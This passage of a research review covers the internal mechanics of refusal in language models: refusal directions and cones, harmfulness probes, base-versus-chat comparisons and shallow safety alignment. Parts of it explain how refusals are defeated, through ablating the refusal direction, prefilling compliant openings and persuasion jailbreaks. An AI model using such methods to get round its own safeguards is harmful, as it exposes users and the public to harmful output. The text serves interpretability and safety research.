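A question about a fictional person isn't harmful, and the matching removes most differences in style, so the shared part probably relates to refusing. The logit lens supports this, since at the last layer the shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. However, a general signal that something is wrong with a request would also fit the data. The sharing is also uneven, because classifiers trained to recognise safety refusals sorted the knowledge requests with 80% to 86% accuracy, while those trained on the knowledge requests managed only 58% to 63% on safety, not far above chance.

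### Cones of refusal directions

Instead of averaging activations, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for vectors that pass both of Arditi's tests and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to b_N contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

A cone with two basis vectors at right angles is a flat wedge, and one with three is a solid corner. In all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. They tested 256 vectors sampled from each cone. Some had weak effects, and this became more common as the number of dimensions grew. The effects weakened less in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models' activations contain more numbers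 (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the smallest).

A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several mechanisms for refusal. Suppose a later layer adds the two numbers in an activation, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 4. A harmful request at (3, 3) has a total of 6, and a harmless one at (1, 1) has a total of 2. Setting either number in the harmful request to zero lowers the total to 3, so the model answers. Adding 3 to either number in the harmless request raises the total to 5, so the model refuses. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore both pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency, and so does every direction between them. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the model uses a single sum to decide whether to refuse.

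Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that directions at right angles can still affect each other across layers. They found a refusal direction at right angles to r, but the two were not independent. When they removed each in turn, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined.

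Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together also had a larger effect than removing one. These results are better evidence for separate mechanisms, because they make it unlikely that one direction works by changing another. But the directions could still contribute to the same later sum. The two directions in the example above would pass the stricter test almost perfectly in an activation with thousands of other numbers, since removing one leaves the amount of the other unchanged.

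The search may also have favoured directions that converge, because it aimed them all at the same target replies. Wollschläger and colleagues had produced the refusals and harmful answers among these replies by steering with r, and they note that the shared targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### Small directions with their own triggers

Pan and colleagues used a different method, finding several directions in the shift in activations caused by a further round of safety fine-tuning. Their method always produces directions at right angles to each other, so the test of whether the directions are distinct is whether they have different effects.

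At layer 14, the largest direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter, such as "divisive ideologies". A smaller direction, which responded to hypothetical stories, weakened the direction that dominates at layer 25, while another, which responded to mentions of ChatGPT, strengthened it. These labels are tentative because Pan and colleagues illustrate them with a single hand-made prompt.

The removal experiment is stronger evidence. Removing one small direction at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of disguised requests it had learned to refuse, but left its refusals of other families intact. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 stopped all the refusals. If the small direction were another version of the general refusal direction, removing it should have affected every family. The results suggest that different cues feed into a shared direction in later layers.

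Pan and colleagues also compared these directions with an ordinary probe for refusal. All of them were nearly at right angles to the probe, but the best of the first 100 at each layer was almost as accurate. They infer that the probe adds up several signals, and the same could be true of r.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Most studies of refusal use harmful requests of roughly one kind, but models also decline requests for other reasons. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some categories covered content such as hate speech, crime or unqualified professional advice. Others covered requests that were incomplete, needed an ability the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. One covered over-refusal.

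In Gemma, the cosines between directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain this, because repeated estimates of the same category's direction had cosines of at least 0.95 with each other. The directions for the content categories were more similar to each other than to the rest.

Yet the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them. Stronger steering made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The paper's main comparison uses settings so strong that the models refused almost everything, so it could hardly reveal differences between the directions. At weaker settings, which are more informative, two directions in Gemma gave nearly the same trade-off at different strengths. The crime direction at strength 30 made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66%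 of harmless ones. The direction for questions with no determinate answer needed strength 60 to reach 98% and 71%.

The wording of the refusals did change. When steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, Gemma based every refusal on its limitations as an AI. With the general safety direction, it always cited harm or ethics. The effect was less clear in Llama, where the first direction most often led to refusals about safety (48%).

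Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more often they fired on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Of the top 1,000 features at each layer they examined, 878 to 893 were common to all 11 categories. They describe these common features as a shared core of refusal features, with a tail of others tied to particular topics or styles. Steering with ten of a category's top features produced a trade-off similar to that of the original directions, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

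The size of the core is uncertain. Each list contains 1,000 features, whereas steering used only ten, and the harmless requests for ten of the categories came from the same pool, which may have raised the same features' rank in every list. It is also unclear what the features represent. A language model labelled one of them as a request for harmful communications in one analysis and as a request for an unsupported format in another.

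The removal results suggest that the categories share something, but they are hard to interpret. In a pooled test, most single-category directions stopped few refusals when removed, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse. But in the pooled test, removing it stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, even though about 65% of the requests were in the content categories. Joad and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

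### Reconciling one direction with many

The single-direction and many-direction results answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Arditi and colleagues asked whether one direction is enough to control refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether other directions can control it too. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested both in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and steering with two, three or five helped little more. But different ways of extracting the direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well.

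A shared core would explain much of this. Suppose that the direction for each category k is

r_k = c + s_k

where c is the same for every category and the specific parts s_k are at right angles to c and to each other. If c and s_k are equally long, any two category directions have a cosine of 0.5, which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Each category direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the core. Averaging all 11 shrinks the specific parts, because they point in different directions, and raises the cosine with the core to 0.96. This could be why the mixed direction worked so much better than most of the single ones. It could also help to explain why r worked so broadly for Arditi and colleagues, who had drawn their harmful requests from four collections.

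The core might be specific to how a model refuses, or it might be a later step where all kinds of refusal converge. Son and colleagues favour a version of the second idea, in which the model first commits to refusing and only specifies its reasons in the last layers. Researchers could test this by adding a category's direction at an early layer while holding the shared direction at its normal value in later layers. If the refusals disappeared, the category direction would have to work through the shared one, and if they persisted, the model would have another route to refusal.

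Models may well have another mechanism for refusals that have nothing to do with harm. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to refuse every request, however harmless. Removing the safety direction did little to stop these refusals, and removing up to five directions extracted for them didn't work reliably either. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies became less coherent. However, they extracted these directions at the end of complete replies, whereas they extracted the safety direction from requests alone. The failure may therefore be due more to the extraction method than to the number of mechanisms.

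### Looking for a helpfulness direction

If refusal examples give a model a refusal direction, helpful examples might give it a helpfulness direction. In one sense the model already has one, −r, which points from harmful to harmless requests. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes steering with a negative multiple of r as a way to encourage compliance. But −r is just r with its sign changed, so it would exist even if helpful training had added nothing to the activations.

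A separate direction would have to come from a different contrast. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed two candidates. One is the difference between the model's activations under instructions to be compliant and its activations under opposite instructions. The other, called the assistant axis, separates prompts that bring out the model's usual assistant character from prompts that disrupt it.

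| Cosine with the refusal direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant character | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Assistant axis | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | −0.03 |

A direction exactly opposite to refusal would have a cosine of −1 with it. Both candidates have only slightly negative cosines, so they are mostly unrelated to refusal. However, it is unclear whether helpful examples produced either one. The first comes from instructions about how to behave, and the second concerns the assistant's character as a whole, which presumably includes its readiness to refuse.

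Alternatively, the model may comply by default and refuse only when something triggers a refusal. The removal experiments fit this view, because models without the component along r still gave coherent answers. But a score of zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the two-dimensional example, the harmless mean scored 2, so removal left every request further from the harmful mean than an average harmless request. Such a result can't show whether removal took away a refusal signal or added a compliance signal.

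*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the activations of a helpful reply lay in a basin, a region where the model tends to correct small disturbances. At many tokens there was a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. Refusals had a deep basin around them and a shallow one in the direction of compliance. This symmetry is some evidence that compliance is a stable state in its own right rather than a simple default, at least once the reply is under way.

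None of these studies tested for a helpfulness direction the way Arditi and colleagues tested for a refusal direction. A convincing test would compare a model before and after training on helpful examples alone. If a helpfulness direction exists, removing it should stop the trained model from answering harmless requests without making it refuse them, and adding it to the original model should make that model answer more of them. There may be no such direction, because helpful answers vary far more than refusals do, and what helpful answers have in common may be spread over much of the model.

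## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

To refuse correctly, a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and decline only the harmful ones. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, already make this distinction fairly well and sometimes decline harmful requests. Refusal examples may therefore mostly train a model to decline more often when it already recognises a request as harmful. Much of the evidence supports this, but chat training also changes the refusal direction, and some models learn to refuse far better when the training examples pair each refusal with its request.

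### Base models already refuse some requests

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared base models with their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests, and chat training raised this to 90%. Both versions refused 3% of harmless requests.

Base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Web text collected since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 may contain its refusals, which would act as refusal examples for any base model trained on that text. Kissane and colleagues say they know little about the pretraining text of two of their models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. They also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. So a base model can refuse without having learned from ChatGPT's output, but that output could account for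 much of the 48%.

In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model caused refusals, and removing it stopped them. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training reinforces a mechanism these base models already have. The evidence from LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, went against this conclusion. The mechanism may therefore come from assistant-like text in the pretraining data rather than from pretraining in general.

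### Base models separate harmful from harmless requests

A model could distinguish harmful requests internally and still answer them. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested for this in four families of small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). For each request, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value of each number in the activation across the request's tokens, then fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and scored new requests by their projection onto it.

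The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The average was 0.982, and the lowest, for the base version of Gemma 3, was 0.970. Within a family, the base and chat versions differed by at most 0.013. Removing the refusal direction from the chat models changed AUROC by no more than 0.003, so detecting harmful requests doesn't seem to depend on that direction.

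These figures slightly overstate how well the method works. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless requests, the method caught about 80% of harmful ones. The requests were also all in English and plainly worded.

The direction fitted to a base model usually worked in its chat version too. In three families, the two versions' directions were 17° to 39° apart, and using the base direction in the chat model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. The exception was Gemma 3, where the directions were 73° apart and using the base direction reduced the share of harmful requests caught at the 1% setting from 75% to 18%. A direction fitted to the chat model itself still worked well, so chat training had moved the signal without weakening it.

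Any such result may reflect differences between the datasets rather than harm. Every request in AdvBench, a common source of harmful requests, ends in a full stop, while requests in Alpaca usually don't. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, and therefore removed the final punctuation before fitting anything. The directions also separated harmful requests from the harmless questions in XSTest, which use much of the same vocabulary, with average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998, so simple keyword detection is a less likely explanation. But the harmful requests came from other collections, so differences in phrasing could have helped. XSTest's own harmful questions, which differ from the harmless ones by only a few words, would have been a stricter test.

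The finding seems to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, who saw separate clusters in Llama's chat models but not in its base models. However, the two studies' measures can disagree. Jain and colleagues' τ is the difference between a request's distances to the two means. This equals the difference between the squared distances, divided by the sum of the distances. If the squared distances are 101 and 100, τ is about 0.05. A base model whose activations spread widely can therefore have a τ near zero for every request, even if the sign of τ is nearly always right. The studies also used different requests, and Llorente-Saguer used every token of each one.

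### What transfers from a base model to its chat version

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared refusal with truthfulness, which gives a useful baseline for how much chat training changes a direction. They computed a truthfulness direction as the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in.

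Chat training evidently changed the model's internal representation of truthfulness very little. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the base model's activations classified statements from the chat model's activations with accuracy within four percentage points of the chat model's own probe on all six datasets. Adding the base model's truthfulness direction to the chat model's activations was also about as effective at flipping its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as adding the chat model's own direction. The two scores were within 0.04 of each other on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

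To study refusal, Du and colleagues took 128 requests each from AdvBench and Alpaca, then steered each chat model with either its own refusal direction or the base model's. The table gives the share of requests refused.

| Chat model | Harmful, unaltered | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, unaltered | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
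|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that chat training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. This is clear for Gemma but less clear for Qwen, where removing the base model's direction stopped most refusals.

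The comparison has two weaknesses for Llama. First, the base direction was only partly effective in the base model itself. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but removing it lowered refusals of harmful ones only from 21% to 17%, so there was little reason to expect removing it to work in another model. Second, the two directions came from different places in the prompt, because Du and colleagues chose the most effective token for each model. This was the last token for the chat model and the fourth from last for the base model. Only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon follow the request in the base model's prompt, so the fourth token from the end is probably part of the request. The truthfulness directions, by contrast, all came from the same layer and token.

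A low cosine between the two refusal directions wouldn't prove that the representation of harm had changed either. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks harm and the second tracks refusal. If harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 3) in the chat model, the cosine between these differences is only 0.32, although the harm component is the same. Adding (1, 3) to the base model would supply the refusal component it lacks, whereas adding (1, 0) to the chat model would supply no refusal component. This could partly explain why Kissane and colleagues could transfer a direction from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues had little success transferring one from base to chat.

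Du and colleagues also tested a second model, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same Llama base on a dataset called Tülu 3. Removing this model's refusal direction from Llama's official chat version cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made that version refuse 98% of harmless requests. Two separate training runs had produced similar directions. Either fine-tuning this base model tends to produce a particular way of refusing, or the two sets of refusal data were much alike.

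### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

The choice of token may matter even within a single chat model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the markers that introduce the reply. The study used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

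At each position, Zhao and colleagues formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the mistakes were closer to the cluster that matched them in harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. Checking the mistakes separates harm from refusal better than the usual comparison, in which the model refuses every harmful request.

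The difference between the means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two have different roles. To test this, they turned each request into a question about harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't.

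| Request in the question | Unaltered answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the cake example, the harmfulness direction produced the opposite of a refusal, so it doesn't just produce words of refusal. The example reveals little about the refusal direction, because a push towards "No" has no visible effect when the answer is already "No". The bomb example is more informative. With the refusal direction added, the model answered that a request to make a bomb couldn't cause harm, which is the reverse of what a harm signal should produce. The direction seems to favour negative answers whatever the question. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may elicit words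 of refusal rather than a decision to decline. They added that without the two set answers, a steered model sometimes declines and sometimes replies with something like "No".

*HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and proposes training that ties the two directions together. However, two different directions can represent the same concept. Llorente-Saguer extracted two directions from the same layer of the same chat models, one from the last token and one from the maximum over all tokens. They were about 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests well, even on activations extracted by the other method. We can't tell from the angle whether they are two views of one feature or two separate features. The mistaken refusals and the question about harm are therefore better evidence for separate signals than a low cosine similarity is.

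Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness signal into a safety classifier, Latent Guard, which checks which cluster a request falls into at its last token. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen 2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. But in Llorente-Saguer's retest on plainly worded requests, Latent Guard caught only 58% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. So the internal signal is useful mainly where the model's own refusals fail, and it is not a better detector in general. Zhao and colleagues report that the signal also largely survives later training to accept harmful requests.

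### Features that seem to appear only after chat training

If chat training builds new mechanisms for refusal, the chat model should have features that the base model lacks. Researchers can look for these with a crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It learns a single list of features, each with one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base vector has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

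Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such features are not new at all. The original training method penalises the length of both vectors. Suppose a feature contributes 0.1 to the base model's activation and 1 to the chat model's, and the crosscoder minimises

(contribution − length)² + 0.3 × length

For the base model, leaving the feature out adds 0.01 to the crosscoder's loss, while representing it in full adds 0.03, so the best length is exactly zero. For the chat model, it is 0.85. The crosscoder therefore lists the feature as unique to the chat model, although the base model has a weak version of it. A feature can also look new because the crosscoder represents the same concept in the base model by combining other features.

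Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the original method had labelled as unique to the chat model in Gemma 2 2B failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, and most of the features it labelled as unique passed.

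Several of the remaining features concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the features unique to the chat model activate mainly on the markers around requests and replies, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

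These features could be new refusal mechanisms created by chat training, or old refusal features that training connected to harmful requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs.

### Learning to refuse from replies alone

If a model learns to recognise harm during pretraining, it should be able to do so without ever having seen a harmful request paired with a refusal. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* using response tuning, which leaves requests out of the training data. The model is trained only on replies, each preceded by an opening marker, so training raises the probability of a reply on its own, p(y), instead of its probability given a request, p(y | x). Requests appear only at test time.

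An and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary replies from an existing dataset and added as many as 500 refusals that gave reasons. They trained four base models on these replies alone and, for comparison, on the replies paired with their requests. The table gives the results for replies from Alpaca. The harmful requests came from four test sets and the harmless ones from XSTest.

| Base model | Harmful refused, replies alone, no refusals | Harmful refused, replies alone, 500 refusals | Harmful refused, pairs, 500 refusals | Harmless refused, replies alone, 500 refusals | Harmless refused, pairs, 500 refusals |
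|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 45% | 90% | 14% | 34% |

Every model refused harmful requests far more often than harmless requests that sound harmful. Refusals made up about a third of the training replies, so a model that ignored the request and only matched that proportion would refuse about a third of all requests, harmful or not. The training data contained reasons for refusing but no requests, so the models must have drawn on pretraining to work out which requests those reasons applied to.

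Bayes' rule shows how this could work. The odds that a model refuses a given request are

odds of refusal in general × p(request | refusal) / p(request | answer)

Suppose pretraining has taught the model that a refusal is 20 times as likely as an answer to have a given harmful request before it, and that the reverse holds for a harmless request. If the overall odds of a refusal are 1 to 99, the model refuses 17% of harmful requests. Training on replies alone might raise the overall odds to 1 to 2 without changing the 20-fold ratios. The model would then refuse 91% of harmful requests but only 2% of harmless ones. Real models needn't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows that making refusals more common in general can be enough to make a model refuse selectively.

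However, the models didn't necessarily recognise harm. Many of the refusals mention what they decline, such as violence towards animals or help with a crime. A base model might give a refusal that mentions crime a higher probability after a request about crime because the two share a topic. Stock refusals that give no reason would test this, because they don't mention the topic.

### How much the refusal examples add

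On this evidence, refusal examples could work mostly by connecting the model's existing recognition of harm to a new output. A stronger link to refusal would itself change the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt, as in the example with (1, 0) and (1, 3), so the most obvious objection, that the refusal direction changes, is weaker than it looks.

The gap between training on replies alone and training on pairs is harder to explain. Pairing the refusals with requests raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 49% to 89%. Unfamiliarity with the prompt format can't easily account for this, since human raters found 95% of Mistral's ordinary answers acceptable after training on replies alone and 99% after training on pairs. The pairs must have taught the model something more specific to refusal, perhaps a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing,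 or which requests its developers want it to refuse. The gap was just as large for Gemma 2 2B and almost vanished for Gemma 2 9B, so larger models may need the pairs less, though size can't be the whole explanation because Mistral is nearly as large as Llama and did much worse. The choice of ordinary replies also mattered. With replies from another dataset, LIMA, Llama refused more harmful requests after training on replies alone (85%) than after training on pairs (77%).

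It is also unclear whether chat models still use the base model's ability to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues steered only chat models, so safety training may have helped to create the harmfulness direction they found. Du and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed the base model's direction from chat models at every layer. A chat model that relied on that direction to recognise harm should have stopped refusing. Qwen mostly did, but Gemma and Llama did not. Those two models may recognise harm in a new way after training, or the base model's direction may have captured too little of the old way. A better test would be to find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request in a base model, then remove it from the chat version.

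## Whether refusal training changes more than the first words

If refusal examples mostly connect a model's recognition of harm to a new output, that connection may affect only the start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. The evidence about outputs is solid, but it doesn't show that the change inside the model is small. Models can also recover a clear signal of harm well into a reply, although they seldom act on it without further training or a prompt to start again.

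### Two meanings of "shallow"

Safety training can be shallow in its outputs, changing the model's predictions at only a few positions in the reply. It can also be shallow internally, with refusal depending on only a few layers or features, such as a single refusal direction.

A model can be shallow in one sense and not the other. It may need many layers to work out what a request is for before it can choose between "I'm sorry" and "Sure", so a change in one output token can depend on a lot of computation. Another model might be able to return to refusing at any point in a reply, but always through the same direction, so that removing that direction would stop all its refusals. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that depth may have several dimensions, but the other one they discuss is whether safety survives later training.

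An early change isn't necessarily superficial. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The trained model then differs from the base model mostly in the assessment and decision, rather than in the opening of the refusal. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so these few early tokens controlled what followed.

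### Where a chat model differs from its base model

Qi and colleagues compared models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a request x and a reply y, the divergence at position t is

D_t = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log [ p_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_t is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer. If the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.05 and the chat model gives it 0.99, the divergence is about 2.9. If the probabilities later in the reply are 0.01 and 0.02, it is only 0.004.

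The researchers measured D_t along harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The chat models would almost never write these answers themselves, so the measurement shows what they would predict if a harmful answer were already under way. After the first few tokens, their predictions are close to the base models'.

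Qi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving base models the opening of a refusal and letting them continue. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to harmful output.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When no opening was supplied, the chat versions scored 0% and 2.1%. A base model that learned only to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" would therefore look almost as safe as a chat model on this test. In practice, Llama 2's chat version begins 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

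However, the divergence reflects everything that separates a chat model from its base model, not just refusal training. Qi and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had seen the divergence fade in the same way outside safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. The count fell from 45 early in the reply to 35 later in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that much of the difference concerns style. The comparison is imperfect because it paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3. Still, it suggests that the divergence also fades outside refusals, even if the models differ more in harmful contexts.

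### Why training can stop at the opening

The usual training objectives allow a model to learn only the opening of a refusal. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but would continue the answer with a probability of 1 if that token appeared. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks perfectly safe even though training has changed nothing after the first token.

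Ordinary refusal examples don't penalise a model for changing only the first words of its replies. People rarely write a reply that starts to answer a harmful request and then refuses, so supervised training contains almost no such cases. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests all begin with refusals, it gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

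Once a refusal has begun, the rest is also easy to predict, more so than the rest of a helpful reply. An answer about printing photographs that starts with "Use" could go on to recommend any of several papers or printer settings. Later tokens in a helpful reply should therefore carry more information for training than those in a refusal, though a base model may already have learned much of the content.

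Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, developed this idea into an account of training. They define autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue a reply in the way it began. In the idealised version, after some position the base model gives each next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the raw scores barely affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the predicted probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than

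C√(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the raw scores. They further prove that if the training steps are small enough, predictions at these later positions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off. This is direct evidence that later tokens are easier for base models to predict, but the observed probabilities were around 0.5, far from the near-certainty they assume in the proof. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which would hold for any prediction, however uncertain. They acknowledge that the measurements support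 only a softer version of their assumption.

The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, and it better shows the size of the effect. A later token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the largest possible correction, so predictability weakens the training signal but doesn't remove it. The repeated wording of refusal openings may explain some of the remaining difference.

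*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives another explanation, which applies to reinforcement learning that penalises the harm of the whole reply. Young proves that the penalty's gradient at each token depends on the covariance between the slope of that token's log probability and the expected harm of the finished reply, given the text up to and including that token. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or answer, and its first token settles which it does. The expected harm is 0.5 before that token, and afterwards it is 0 for a refusal or 1 for an answer. Later tokens don't change it, so the penalty produces no gradient at their positions.

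The argument is exact for this gradient, but it doesn't prove that later predictions stay the same. Young reaches that conclusion by treating each position as if it had its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening can also change its later predictions.

Bach and colleagues instead attribute shallowness to gradients that weaken with position in all autoregressive training. If they are right, the effect should occur in every kind of reply. If Lyu and colleagues are right, it should depend on how predictable the continuation is, and if Young is right, on the point at which harm is determined. Researchers could test these explanations with refusals that open alike but continue with specific, varied reasons. If predictability is the main cause, training on these refusals should change the model's predictions of later words more than training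 on stock refusals does.

Preference training can affect tokens beyond the opening of a reply, and how far the effect extends depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Even ordinary DPO suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of harmful replies, by an average of 3.3, and the staged version raised that average to 9.0.

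### Whether the model loses track of the harm

A model that continues a harmful answer might have stopped representing the request as harmful, or it might still represent the harm without acting on it. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) favour the first explanation in *From Shallow to Deep*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish 100 harmful requests from AdvBench from 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, using Llama 2 7B Chat's final-layer activations at the end of each request. The probe was more than 98% accurate at that point, but little better than chance after they forced the reply to begin with compliant wording.

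This result doesn't show that the information is gone, because the researchers did not retrain the probe for later tokens. Suppose that at the end of the request, harmful activations are at (2, 0) and harmless ones are at (0, 0). A probe separates them by checking whether the first number exceeds 1. If the compliant opening moves the harmful activations to (0, 2) and leaves the harmless ones at (0, 0), the old probe classifies every request as harmless and is right half the time. A new probe that uses the second number would still separate them perfectly.

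The probe's original accuracy may not reflect harm either. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, and a probe reading the end of the request could pick this up. If Zhou and colleagues' probe relied partly on punctuation, its accuracy would drop once the reply was under way.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a strong signal of harm much later in the reply by pausing it and inserting the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. Linear probes trained on activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the reply's last token were consistently worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, two-dimensional maps of the activations showed the two groups separating more clearly at the markers as the reply grew, but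 becoming more mixed at the last token.

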